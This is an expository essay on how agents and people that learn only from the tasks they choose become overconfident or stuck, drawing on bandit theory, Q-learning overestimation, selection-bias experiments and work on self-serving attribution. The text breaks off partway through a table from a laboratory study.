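Stopping on good results is the exception that matters most here, because an agent can become overconfident this way while repeating a single task and counting every attempt. Imagine a musician who plays a difficult passage until it comes out clean, then moves on. If each try has a 20% chance of coming out clean, this takes five tries on average. But the success rate that the musician observes is one divided by the number of tries, and this averages

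*μ* ln(1/*μ*) / (1 − *μ*) = 0.2 × 1.609 / 0.8 ≈ 40%,

which is twice the true rate.

Most of the excess comes from quick successes. One musician in five gets the passage right on the first try and records a success rate of 100%. Another 16% need two tries and record 50%, and 13% need three and record 33%. In all, 59% of musicians record a rate above 20%. If they pooled their tries, they would get the true rate of one in five, because those who needed more tries contribute more to the pool.

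The error doesn't last if the musician keeps playing the passage. Someone who got it right the first time and then plays it 20 more times will play it cleanly about four more times, for a record of 5 out of 21, or 24%. The overestimate remains if the musician stops after the first success and estimates their success rate from that record. Fixing the number of tries in advance removes the bias.

### Why greedy choice can settle on a worse option

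Even an agent that ends up well calibrated on its chosen task may have chosen the wrong one. In a bandit problem, a *greedy* agent always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose it tries a better task and a worse one once each, and only the worse one succeeds. The better task now has an average of 0, and the worse task's average can never fall that low because it already includes a success, so the agent never tries the better task again. If the true success rates are 70% and 60%, this happens 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a case in which the greedy agent gets stuck with probability 1/4, and points out that greedy choice would work if the agent saw the reward of every option in every round.

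Economists call this *incomplete learning*, meaning that an agent who goes on choosing forever has some chance of trying the best option only a finite number of times. In 1974 Michael Rothschild showed that it can happen even to a shop that experiments optimally with its prices. Banihashem and colleagues later proved that the failure rate of greedy choice can fall only slowly as the agent starts with more data. If two options are close in quality and the agent begins with *n* trials of each, the chance that it never chooses the better one is at least a constant divided by √*n*, so quadrupling the initial data only halves this minimum.

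Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, establish exactly when greedy choice fails in problems with a finite set of possible worlds. It depends on whether there is what they call a *decoy*. Suppose job A succeeds 70% of the time and job B 60%, but the agent also considers it possible that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%. This second possibility is a decoy because B would be the right choice in that world and would succeed just as often as it does in reality. An agent that believes in the decoy does job B, succeeds 60% of the time as it expects, and so never has a reason to reconsider.

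Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy agent has some chance of getting stuck on it forever, though the chance may be very small. If none exists, greedy choice succeeds. For example, an agent that knew the two success rates add up to 130% could work out A's rate from B's. Almost any sensible rule would solve problems this easy. When options reveal nothing about each other, learning failures are typical, according to the summary of these results in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026).

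Greedy choice can do better when the agent sees information about each case, such as a patient's age and symptoms, before it decides. If the cases vary enough, different actions look best for different cases, so the agent tries them all without intending to experiment. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy choice works when rewards follow a linear formula and the cases are diverse, but fails for almost all problems in which the agent knows only that similar cases have similar rewards.

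An agent can also get stuck after weighing the value of information correctly. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, considers a traveler who repeatedly chooses between a short path through grass that may hide a snake and a long detour that is certainly safe. The traveler knows how bad a snakebite is but not how often snakes are there, and cares somewhat less about later trips than about earlier ones. Under the best strategy, the traveler switches at most once, from the grass to the detour, and only right after a bite. A traveler who keeps taking the grass path learns the true risk, but one who switches never goes back, even if snakes are rare enough to make the grass the better path.

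A stuck agent isn't overconfident about the task it keeps doing. Its mistake concerns the task it gave up, which it underrates.

### Inflating estimates on purpose

The usual remedy for getting stuck is *exploration*, which means attempting a task for the information it gives, even when another task looks better. *Upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) algorithms explore by exaggerating the value of each option. They add a bonus to each option's average reward and pick the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an option is tried more often.

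Suppose the bonus is 2 divided by the square root of the number of attempts. Job B has succeeded 70 times in 100, so its total is 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90. Job A has succeeded once in four attempts, so its total is 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25, and the agent does job A. If A keeps succeeding a quarter of the time, its total drops below 0.90 after six more attempts, and the agent returns to B. If A's early failures were bad luck, its average would rise, and the agent would have avoided abandoning a good option.

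The method works because of the asymmetry behind the hot stove effect. An overestimate leads to attempts that correct it, while an underestimate may last forever, so the algorithm errs toward overestimates. Banihashem and colleagues show that mild optimism isn't enough. If the bonus has a fixed strength, bad luck will sometimes push a good option's estimate so low that even with the bonus, the agent never tries it again. The standard algorithm, UCB1, avoids this by letting the bonus grow slowly with the number of rounds, so every option is eventually tried again. Pessimistic agents, who subtract from their estimates of uncertain options, fail about as often as agents who use plain averages. But when many people share their results, only a small fraction of them need to be optimists, since everyone can learn from what the optimists try.

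The inflated total guides the agent's choice but doesn't represent its confidence. In the example, the agent acts as if job A were certain to succeed, even though it has recorded a 25% success rate for that job. A UCB total would make the algorithm look very overconfident if read as a probability of success, but the averages the algorithm keeps are, if anything, slightly too low. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the downward bias for the best option soon vanished under a UCB algorithm but leveled off under greedy choice, because some greedy runs had abandoned that option after bad luck.

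### The overestimates that survive

An agent that chooses its own tasks will correct an overestimate only if the overestimate is large enough to make it attempt the task. Suppose it knows that one task succeeds 70% of the time and believes that another succeeds 60% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. If it always picks the task that looks best, it will never attempt the second one, and its 40-point error will last as long as the first task is available. Similarly, an agent that accepts only tasks it rates above 50% will never discover that a task it rates at 40% is hopeless.

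Correction can also stop partway. In the opening example, the agent dropped job A when its estimate for A fell just below job B's 60%, which left that estimate 8 points too high. In general, attempts lower an inflated estimate to about the level of the next best option, but not necessarily to the true value.

These leftover errors do no harm while the better option lasts, since the agent would decline the task even if it knew the true success rate. They become harmful when circumstances change. If the 70% task disappears and the only alternative succeeds half the time, the agent turns to the task it believes will succeed 60% of the time. It is then badly overconfident about what it attempts, but only briefly. If it holds its belief as firmly as it would after ten attempts, about four attempts at the true rate of 20% will bring its estimate below 50%.

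People may not make many such errors. In *Why so gloomy?*, Guo and Yu (2018) had 107 students play 200 short games, each with 15 choices among four fishing holes. Fish were plentiful in some lakes and scarce in others, and the students saw sample catches from each lake. At the end of each game, 32 of the students estimated the success rates of the holes they had never tried. Their estimates were significantly too low in three of the four kinds of lake, and not significantly wrong in the fourth. The hot stove effect can't fully explain this, because the students had no bad experiences with those holes. Guo and Yu suggest that low expectations make up for other flaws in how people play, including a tendency to assume that success rates keep changing when they are fixed.

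A false preference between equally good options can persist, though the evidence on when it does is mixed. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people drew from two identical sources but at first saw many more draws from one than from the other. People settled early on a supposed favorite and kept their false belief when three-quarters of outcomes were gains and the rest losses, but they tried both sources and corrected it when only a quarter were gains. Vanlooy and colleagues then tested rewards and losses separately. A false preference lasted when people were trying to avoid a bad outcome, but not when they were pursuing a reward and the worst outcome was getting nothing.

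### Traps from generalizing too early

Agents usually use results from one task to judge similar ones, which speeds up learning but can spread a mistake. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) calls a false belief that survives extensive experience a *learning trap*, and studies one that arises when people generalize from too few features.

In the task described in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), participants saw pictures of bees that differed in four ways, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body, and chose whether to approach each one for honey. They gained 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and lost 3 for approaching a dangerous one. A quarter of the bees were dangerous, and these had a certain combination of two features, such as six legs and stripes. Fewer than 25% of people discovered the full rule when they learned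 the outcome only for bees they approached, but most did when they also saw what the avoided bees would have done.

Many participants who missed the full rule used a simpler one. After a few stings from six-legged bees, a participant may decide to avoid all bees with six legs. Half of the six-legged bees are friendly, but the participant never finds out. Out of every 16 bees, people using the simple rule approach eight and earn 8 points, while the full rule would earn them 12. All eight bees they approach are friendly, so they can be completely confident about their choices and be right every time. Language-model agents that write themselves general lessons after a chance failure run a similar risk.

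Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 215 people and added a version with the payoffs reversed, so that a quarter of the bees gave 3 points and the rest took away 1. Among people who saw outcomes only for bees they approached, the odds of using the full rule rather than the simple one in the final test were about eight times higher with the reversed payoffs than with the original ones. The advantage remained in a second experiment, in which participants knew in advance how common gains and losses were.

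Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra attention that people pay to losses. But reversing the payoffs also reverses the error. In the original version, the simple rule makes people avoid friendly bees, so they never find out that they underestimated them. In the reversed version, it makes them approach eight bees, four of which are dangerous, so they overestimate half of the bees they approach and get stung. The hot stove effect alone would predict that people correct the second error more easily. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because losses were frequent in the same version in which errors were visible.

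Traps may do more harm when the environment changes. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports two experiments with 316 people in which the features that predicted gains and losses changed during learning. Again, people who saw only the outcomes of their own choices often fell into a trap.

### When an agent learns from its own estimates

So far the agent has compared its estimates with actual results. In *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error to take a series of actions, it often compares them partly with other estimates. The widely used method called Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves this estimate toward a target:

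target = *r* + *γ* × (highest *Q* among the actions available in the next situation),

where *r* is the reward just received and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The reward in this formula is real, but the second term is the highest of several noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse makes it too high on average. The error spreads backward because each inflated estimate enters the targets for earlier situations. Suppose every situation offers three actions, all truly worth zero, and the program's estimates contain fresh errors with a standard deviation of 1 each time it computes a target. The highest of the three errors averages 0.85, as in Smith and Winkler's example. With *γ* = 0.9, each update also passes on nine-tenths of the overestimate already built up at the next step, so the overestimate eventually settles at about 7.6, nine times the original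 0.85.

Researchers have known about this overestimation since the early 1990s and are still working on it. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added random errors averaging zero to the estimates used in the targets, and Q-learning settled on values above the true optimum. According to *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), the bias grows with the number of actions. A well-known remedy, Double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to pick the best action and a second set to value it, so that an upward error in the first set doesn't inflate the value. This can cause underestimates instead, which also grow with the number of actions.

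As in a bandit problem, fresh interaction tends to correct such errors, because a program that overrates an action will take it and receive a lower reward than it predicted. The correction is less reliable than in a bandit problem because the target still contains an estimate, and errors that recur in that estimate will keep pushing values up.

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the maximum is especially dangerous in this setting because the action with the highest estimate may be one that nobody in the data ever took in that situation. Its estimate is then a guess that no recorded outcome can correct. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the persistence of these overestimates to the lack of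 new experience. *SMAC* (2026) describes how the error can reinforce itself. An inflated value makes the program favor the bad action, and that inflated value is then used in later targets.

An offline learner therefore has the hot stove problem in reverse. It can overestimate its favorite action indefinitely, because it never tests the action by taking it. Most offline methods respond by keeping the learner close to actions that appear in the data, or by lowering the values of those that don't. UCB algorithms do the opposite, but overestimating an action is only safe for an agent that will go on to try it. When offline learners start acting for themselves, their performance usually collapses at first, according to *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026), because they meet situations and actions unlike those in their training data.

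## Judging one's own judgement from attempted tasks alone

Recruiters and software agents mostly face new tasks, so they can't correct an estimate by repeating the same task. They have to work out from different tasks how good they are at picking, and what past results imply for a task that only resembles earlier ones. A record of attempted tasks can mislead them about both, even if every entry is accurate.

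### Success without good judgement

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people trust their own judgement so much when research had found it to be poor. Clinicians' predictions, for example, had low validity in some studies and none in others. Einhorn and Hogarth proposed that experience can reward bad judgement.

Suppose a company has 100 applicants, 80 of whom would do well in the job. A manager who hires ten of them at random can expect eight good hires, and may conclude that he is a good judge of character. The 90 applicants he rejected would prove him wrong, since 72 of them, the same proportion, would also have done well, but he doesn't see this because they now work elsewhere. A manager who chose worse than chance, with seven good hires out of ten, might be just as confident in his judgement.

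A success rate shows skill only if it beats the *base rate*, the share of all offered tasks that would succeed. With selective feedback, the agent usually doesn't know the base rate. Einhorn and Hogarth's 1981 review, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarizes their earlier argument that a success rate can also rise because the agent accepts few cases, or because of what the agent does to the cases after accepting them.

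The effect of accepting few cases is easy to calculate for the earlier accept-or-decline example, in which true values and errors had the same variance. Count a task as a success if it is truly worth more than zero, as half of all tasks are. The success rate among accepted tasks is then

(1 + share of tasks declined) / 2.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 75% of the tasks it attempts when it declines half, and at 95% when it declines 90%, with the same judgement in both cases. In the second case, it would also have succeeded at 45% of the tasks it declined. The agent would be right to expect 95% success on other tasks it rates as highly, but wrong to conclude that it can tell which tasks it would succeed at 95% of the time.

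Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate the effect of the agent's own actions with a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Suppose his guesses are worthless, but 70% of customers tip well after good service and 30% after poor service. Then 70% of the customers he favored will tip well, and only 30% of the others will. He sees every tip, but his own service has made his predictions come true. The same could happen to a researcher who gives her best staff to the projects she believes in.

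The waiter could test himself by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well, and good service to some he doesn't. But if his guesses are any good, this will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would run such an experiment even if they understood the problem. They combined these factors with judgement of varying quality in a formal model, and found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgement and stay that way.

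Memory may add to the problem. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered how many times something had happened rather than how often it happened as a share of its chances. Someone who remembers this way may be more impressed by 40 successes in 80 attempts than by 9 in 10.

A false belief in one's own selection skill does little harm while the base rate stays the same. The manager with the hat expects 80% of his hires to do well, and they do. If he moves to a market where only 30% of applicants are suitable and still expects 80%, he will be overconfident by 50 percentage points. This should be fairly obvious to him after ten more hires, unless he blames the poor results on the new market or the new hires' attitude.

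### From easy tasks to hard ones

An overall success rate can also hide large differences in difficulty among tasks. Suppose an agent has attempted 90 easy tasks, with a 95% chance of success on each, and 10 hard ones, with a 30% chance on each. On average, it succeeds at 88.5 of the 100. If it then estimates an 88.5% chance of success on its next task, it will be overconfident by 58.5 points if the task is hard and underconfident by 6.5 points if it is easy.

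These errors cancel as long as nine in ten tasks are easy, so the agent will look calibrated. If half its tasks are hard, its success rate falls to 62.5% and it is overconfident by 26 points. This kind of shift is common because people who do well at easy work tend to get harder work.

The agent in this example could protect itself by sorting its record by difficulty. Ten hard attempts aren't many, but if the chance of success on hard tasks really were 88.5%, the agent would have less than one chance in 10,000 of succeeding on three or fewer. Sorting doesn't help an agent that can't tell which tasks are hard. It also doesn't help an agent with a strict acceptance threshold, which may never have attempted a hard task and so would have a 95% success rate with no failures on hard tasks in its record.

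People's confidence shows a similar pattern. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, describe the *hard-easy effect*, in which overconfidence grows as questions get harder, as one of two fairly stable findings about confidence in general knowledge. An agent that used its overall success rate as its confidence on every task would show the effect very strongly. But any agent whose confidence varies less than its success rate would also show it, whatever the reason. In Moore and Healy's model, the quiz taker's confidence varies less simply because they have an imperfect sense of how the quiz went.

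Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that the hard-easy effect comes partly from how researchers measure it, and that researchers have read too much into it. Someone who gets every question right can't be overconfident, and someone who gets every question wrong can't be underconfident, so errors of any kind tend to produce the pattern at the ends of the scale. A run of bad luck on some questions also makes those questions look harder and people look more overconfident about them. The hard-easy effect is therefore poor evidence that people extend their success from easy tasks to hard ones, though it is consistent with their doing so.

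### When someone else chose the past tasks

Past results can mislead even an agent that compares a new task only with similar past ones, if whoever chose the past tasks had a different impression of them. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, models investors who don't know how their impressions of projects relate to success. An investor looks up past projects that give her the same impression as the new one, and invests if their average return was higher than the cost. This would work perfectly if she could look up every project, but she can look up only those that someone chose to carry out based on their own impression.

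Suppose half of all projects are good, and each investor gets an independent impression of each project that is right 80% of the time. An established investor accepts whatever looks good to him. Out of 100 projects, he accepts 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. A newcomer then forms her own impressions of the same projects.

| Newcomer's impression | All projects | Success rate | Accepted projects | Success rate |
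|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks good | 40 good, 10 bad | 80% | 32 good, 2 bad | 94% |
| Looks bad | 10 good, 40 bad | 20% | 8 good, 8 bad | 50% |

When a new project looks bad to the newcomer, she finds that half of the similar projects in the record succeeded, but the true chance of success is 20%. The record is misleading because all 16 of those projects had looked good to the other investor, while the new one has had no such check. She also overestimates projects that look good to her, but by only 14 percentage points rather than 30. In Jehiel's general model, investors overestimate projects whatever their impression. In a simplified version with two possible returns, the overestimate is largest when the impression is middling, because an extreme impression is so informative that the other investor's opinion adds little.

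### Where the process settles

The newcomer's choices become part of the record that the next newcomer looks at. Jehiel works out the *steady state*, in which the record leads investors to make choices that reproduce it.

Suppose a project is worth accepting if its chance of success is above 40%. If everyone rejected the projects that looked bad to them, such projects would have a 50% success rate in the record, and newcomers would start accepting them. If everyone accepted them, the record would be complete and the rate would be 20%, so newcomers would stop. In the steady state, investors accept about 14% of the projects that look bad to them, which adds just enough failures to bring the apparent success rate down to 40%, where investors are indifferent. They still believe that these projects succeed twice as often as they do, and more data of the same kind will not correct them.

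Learning from better investors makes the bias worse. If the record came only from investors who knew the true odds, they would have rejected everything that looked bad, and the apparent success rate would be back at 50%. If they could foresee every outcome, the record would contain only successes, and a newcomer would think any project was bound to succeed. Jehiel proves that as the share of rational investors grows, the investors who rely on the record overinvest more, or at least no less. Under some conditions, adding rational investors also lowers the average payoff for all investors.

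The bias disappears if all investors get the *same* impression of each project. Every project that someone accepted for looking good then looks good to the newcomer too, and 80% of them succeed, which is the correct figure. Only a few accepted projects look bad to her, because Jehiel assumes that investors occasionally invest regardless of their impression. These projects succeed 20% of the time, which is also correct. The bias therefore arises only when the record omits declined projects and the newcomer's impressions differ from those of the investors who chose the projects.

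### Testing the model with dice

*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) tested these predictions on 192 people in Berlin. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and participants saw one die before choosing whether to invest. In the last ten of 20 rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing made money on average if the chance of success was above 29%. That chance is 36% when the visible die shows 9 and 28% when it shows 8. Someone who calculates correctly and cares only about average earnings will therefore invest only on a 9 or a 10, or 20% of the time.

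Participants knew these rules, so in principle they could ignore past results. But they also saw a growing record of projects that the other two members of their group had faced. For each value of the participant's own die, a chart showed how many projects there had been and what fraction had succeeded. The experiment had four versions, with 48 people in each.

| Version | What the record contained | Predicted investment if people take the record at face value | Actual investment, last five rounds |
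|---|---|---|---|
| Control | All projects | 20% | 28% |
| Selected | Only projects that others had invested in after seeing a different die | 50% | 36% |
| Externality | As in Selected, but one group member was a robot that saw all three dice and invested only in successes | 58% | 42% |
| Correlated | Only projects that others had invested in after seeing the same die | 20% | 29% |

Investment across the versions followed the order that Jehiel's model predicts, and Correlated did not differ significantly from Control, but the effects were much smaller than predicted. Leaving the declined projects out of the record raised investment by 8 percentage points, compared with the 30 points expected if people took the record entirely at face value. Some of the overinvestment was unrelated to selection, since people in the control group invested 28% of the time rather than 20%. Barron and colleagues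 suggest that some people simply like investing. Participants in an additional version, who weren't told how the dice determined success, invested even more than those in Selected, so knowing the rules seems to have partly protected people.

The researchers then ran a simpler experiment online, with 1,000 people across nine versions. Each person made one set of investment choices and chose whether to accept lotteries in two sets, with the odds stated. One set used the correct odds for the investment game, and the other used the odds a person would infer by taking the record at face value. In the main version, 47% of 202 participants invested exactly as often as they accepted the lotteries with face-value odds, and another 25% invested more often. Only 3% matched their choices in the lotteries with the correct odds. About 80% were at least partly naive by this measure.

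That figure needs some caution, because people overinvested in this game even without a record. Barron and colleagues therefore added a version in which a total of 17 was enough for success. Without a record, people's choices in that version were closer to correct, but with a selected record about 80% of participants were again at least partly naive. Using two dice instead of three made people less naive. Leading questions about the problem didn't help, and neither did an extra table showing how many projects earlier investors had taken on, which made it clearer that some were missing.

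### When an agent is its own predecessor

Jehiel's model is about learning from others. An agent that reads its own record avoids this particular bias if it sees each old task just as it did when it accepted it, because it is then in the same position as the Correlated group.

The model fits an individual better when their impressions change. A recruiter who rereads old files after ten years in the job may notice different things in them, and a company may give a new software agent an old agent's log. The impressions don't have to change much. Suppose half of the newcomer's impressions in the earlier example repeat the established investor's, and the other half are independent. Eight accepted projects now look bad to her instead of 16, but half of those eight still succeeded.

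An agent can avoid relying on a false success rate by recording its original confidence with each outcome, then comparing tasks by that confidence rather than by how they look now. If it is 30% confident about a new task but has never accepted one below 50%, it will find no comparable tasks, which is less reassuring but more accurate than a false 50% success rate.

An agent's own record can also reflect information that someone else had. In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) had people choose between a risky and a safe project in each of 100 rounds. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided which project went ahead. Participants learned the risky project's outcome only if it was chosen. In one version, the computers' recommendations depended on whether the risky project was good, and participants did not fully account for this.

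The mistake can be large. Suppose half of the risky projects are good, and each of the two computers independently recommends 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If a participant always recommends the risky project, it will go ahead whenever at least one computer agrees, and it will succeed 73% of the times it goes ahead. But the participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and then the risky project succeeds just half the time. Something similar may happen to a junior doctor whose supervisor quietly takes the difficult patients, because the junior doctor's success rate then depends partly on the supervisor's choices.

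### Filling in the missing outcomes

So far we have assumed that the agent ignores the tasks it declined. It can also treat the outcomes it expected from them as if they had happened. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist, 2007) proposes that when people don't see the real outcome, they store the one they expected in memory. For example, a recruiter who rejects an applicant as unsuitable would remember the applicant as unsuitable, despite never having seen them do the job.

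*Living and Learning* (2012) found evidence of this in two experiments with a recruitment task. When participants got no feedback on the applicants they rejected, they filled the gap with what they expected, which was that those applicants were unsuitable. As a result, people who hired fewer applicants came to believe that fewer applicants were suitable.

Suppose a recruiter sees 100 applicants, of whom 50 are suitable. She hires 20, and 16 of them do well. If she counts all 80 rejected applicants as unsuitable, she will conclude that only 16% of applicants are suitable and that she made the right decision 96 times out of 100. In fact, 34 of the people she rejected were suitable, so she was right 62 times. She has become too pessimistic about applicants and too sure of her ability to judge them. If she had instead ignored the rejected applicants and assumed that everyone was like the people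 she hired, she would have overestimated the suitable share at 80%.

Filling in the outcomes of declined tasks can also make an underestimate worse, whereas the hot stove effect only preserves it. Suppose an agent believes that a kind of task succeeds 40% of the time, as firmly as if it had seen four successes in ten attempts. It declines the next 20 such tasks and counts each as a failure. Its estimate is now four in 30, or 13%, and it holds that estimate more firmly than before, although it has observed no new outcomes.

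The recruiter would do better to fill in probabilities. If she gave each rejected applicant a 42.5% chance of being suitable, the true rate among them, her 80 rejections would count as 34 suitable applicants, and her estimate of the overall share would be correct. This only works because her expectation was already right. Outcomes that an agent fills in from its own expectations can't correct those expectations when they are wrong.

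This may be why selective feedback did no harm in *Constructivist Coding* but did harm in the bee experiments described earlier. If an agent assumes it would have failed the tasks it declined, and is mostly right, its memory ends up close to what full feedback would have produced. But in the bee experiments, anyone who assumed that every six-legged bee was dangerous was wrong about half of them.

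People don't always fill in what is missing. Benjamin Enke's *What you see* (2020) reports experiments in which people who saw only some of the relevant information often treated it as representative of the whole, as most of Barron and colleagues' participants did. Elwin's participants may have filled in the missing outcomes because they had looked at each applicant they rejected and so had an expectation to store, whereas Barron and colleagues' participants never saw the projects that others had declined. If so, agents may be more likely to fill in missing outcomes when they read their own record than when they read someone else's.

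In *Living and Learning*, participants whose task was to perform well hired few applicants and kept their incorrect initial beliefs, because the applicants they hired seemed to confirm them. When the task focused on learning, participants hired more applicants, saw a more representative sample and revised their beliefs.

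## How failures are explained away

An agent can also stay overconfident when it sees its failures clearly, because it blames them on something else. This happens at step 5 of the loop, where the agent explains the outcome. A single failure could be due to low ability, a bad environment (such as a weak team or a hard market) or bad luck, so the agent has to rely on what it already believed to choose between these explanations.

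Suppose a manager and a new employee work on a series of projects, and each of them is either skilled or unskilled. A project succeeds 80% of the time if both are skilled, 50% if only one is, and 20% if neither is. The manager is 90% sure that he is skilled and 50% sure that the employee is. If the first project fails, Bayes' rule lowers his belief in his own skill from 90% to 83% and his belief in the employee's from 50% to 30%. A manager who was only 50% sure of his own skill would have lowered both beliefs to 35%. The confident manager blames himself less and the employee more, although he has made no error in reasoning.

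Psychologists call the tendency to credit one's successes to oneself and blame one's failures on circumstances a *self-serving attribution bias*. *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) cites a 1964 experiment in which people who taught arithmetic to schoolboys tended to credit their own teaching when a pupil did well, and to blame things like his lack of motivation when he did badly. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq show that an inflated opinion of oneself is enough to produce this pattern, even when one reasons correctly from it. Van den Steen's agents also blame outside factors without reasoning badly.

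How an agent explains a failure depends on how ability and environment combine. If a project needs two skilled people, a confident manager concludes from a failure that his employee is unskilled. If one skilled person is enough, he expects to succeed whoever he works with, so he blames bad luck and learns almost nothing about her. In that case, a manager who doubts his own skill would instead conclude that the employee is unskilled too.

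The manager can't learn from more results whether he is skilled if he keeps the same employee. Suppose he is unskilled and she is skilled, so half of their projects succeed. After hundreds of projects he knows that the success rate is 50%, but a skilled manager with an unskilled employee would have the same rate. He started out thinking that explanation was nine times as likely as the true one, and every result has been equally likely under both. He is therefore still 90% sure that he is skilled.

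A manager may be correct to give his next project with his current employee a 50% chance of success, yet overestimate his chances with a new employee, expecting to succeed 62% of the time when the true chance is 35%. In an earlier draft, *It's not my fault! Ego, excuses and perseverance* (2016), Hestermann and Le Yaouanq describe a worker who becomes overoptimistic again after each transfer to a new team. An agent can thus judge its chances in its present work accurately and still overestimate its ability as it moves from job to job.

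### When the agent acts on its excuse

The manager's mistake has not hurt him so far, because he had no decisions to make. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study agents that act on their explanations. Their agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the resulting output, which depends on the action, the agent's ability, and a fixed but unknown feature of the environment, called the *state*. The agent overrates its ability, is certain of that estimate, and uses Bayes' rule to learn about the state.

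In a simple linear case,

output = ability + state − ½ × |action − state|,

plus random noise that averages zero. The state might be an employee's ability, and the action how much work the manager hands over to her. The more able she is, the more he should delegate. Let ability and state both be 10, so the best action is 10 and gives an average output of 20. The agent starts with the right belief about the state, but is certain that its ability is 12. It keeps each action long enough for the noise to average out, then reconsiders.

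In the first round, the agent expects an output of 22 and gets 20. Since it won't question its ability, it looks for a state that would explain the shortfall, and 8.67 fits exactly. A state of 8 would be too low, because the action of 10 would then also have been 2 too high, and output would have been only 19. The agent therefore mistakenly lowers its action to 8.67, which makes the next result worse.

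| Round | Action | Output the agent expects | Actual output | State that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 20 | 8.67 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 20.67 | 19.33 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 7.78 | 19.78 | 18.89 | 7.19 |
| 4 | 7.19 | 19.19 | 18.59 | 6.79 |
| Eventually | 6 | 18 | 18 | 6 |

The agent ends up underrating the state by 4, twice its error about its own ability, and loses 2 in output every period. Its output then matches its expectations exactly, so it stops learning. If its action had been fixed at 10, its belief about the state would have stopped at 8.67 and it would have lost nothing. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning *self-defeating* because the freedom to respond to what it learns makes the agent more mistaken and less productive.

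The damage is greater when getting the action right matters more. If the formula subtracted three-quarters of the distance instead of half, the agent would end up underrating the state by 8 and losing 6 per period. With a bigger penalty, its wrong actions worsen the results more, so it has to believe the state is worse to explain them.

Underrating one's ability does much less harm in this setting. An agent that is certain its ability is 8 expects an output of 18, gets 20, and concludes that the state is 14. When it acts on this belief, output falls to 18 instead of rising to the 22 it now expects, so it lowers its estimate of the state to 11.33. The estimate stays there, and the agent loses only 0.67 per period. The mistaken action again reduces output, but this time the disappointment moves the agent's belief back toward the truth.

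Misplaced blame is also harmless if the best action depends only on the combined effect of ability and state. Suppose team members choose how hard to work, and the best choice depends only on the team's total ability. Someone who overrates himself by 2 will come to underrate his teammates by 2, so he will get the total right and choose the right amount of effort.

### Why the agent doesn't notice, and when it quits

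Heidhues and colleagues prove that an agent whose beliefs have settled could review unlimited data and find nothing wrong, because the differences between its predictions and its results look exactly like the random noise it expects.

The agent could discover its mistake by going back to an action of 10, where it would predict an output of 16 and get 20. If its ability were 12, its results at an action of 6 would imply a state of 6 and those at an action of 10 would imply a state of 8.67, so no single state could explain both. But the agent has no reason to try an action that it expects to lower its output by 2 per period.

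An agent that chooses its tasks can also leave them. Suppose another task pays 19 per period. A realistic agent would stay and produce 20. The overconfident agent stays for the first four rounds, then expects only 18.79 and moves to the worse task because it overrates its ability at the first one. If the alternative paid 21, a realistic agent would take it from the start, while the overconfident one would begin the first task expecting 22 and leave after one round.

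If the other task also depends on ability, the agent overrates its prospects there too, and may keep switching tasks. In each new task it learns mostly about the new circumstances, so it learns about itself more slowly. Heidhues and colleagues found no direct evidence that overconfident people quit good tasks too early, though they note that overconfident chief executives are known for pursuing new ventures such as mergers.

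The assumption that the agent never doubts its ability is extreme. Heidhues and colleagues defend it as a stand-in for people's reluctance to think less of themselves. They also show that an agent that is unsure of its ability can reach the same beliefs if it overestimates its own contribution to the output. People seem to make this error. When researchers asked each spouse in married couples what share of the household chores they did, the couple's two answers typically added up to more than 100%.

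### Laboratory tests

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) tested the model on 171 men in Bonn, most of them students. The men took an intelligence test and estimated their rank a week later. Of the 171, 79 overrated themselves (by about 30 percentile points on average), 79 underrated themselves, and 13 were right.

Each man then had four tries at guessing a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After a guess he saw a payoff, which rose with his test rank and the hidden number and fell with his guess's distance from that number. This closely matches the example above, with rank as ability and the hidden number as the state, and the penalty for distance was almost the same. Printed tables showed the payoff for every combination of guess, rank and number, so nobody had to calculate it. Everyone played six rounds. In half of them, the payoffs shown after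 the second and third guesses were based on the first guess, so later guesses couldn't produce misleading data.

The instructions told participants to guess 0 first. The table shows how far, on average, their later guesses moved from the first, after allowing for differences in the hidden numbers.

| Participants | Feedback | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
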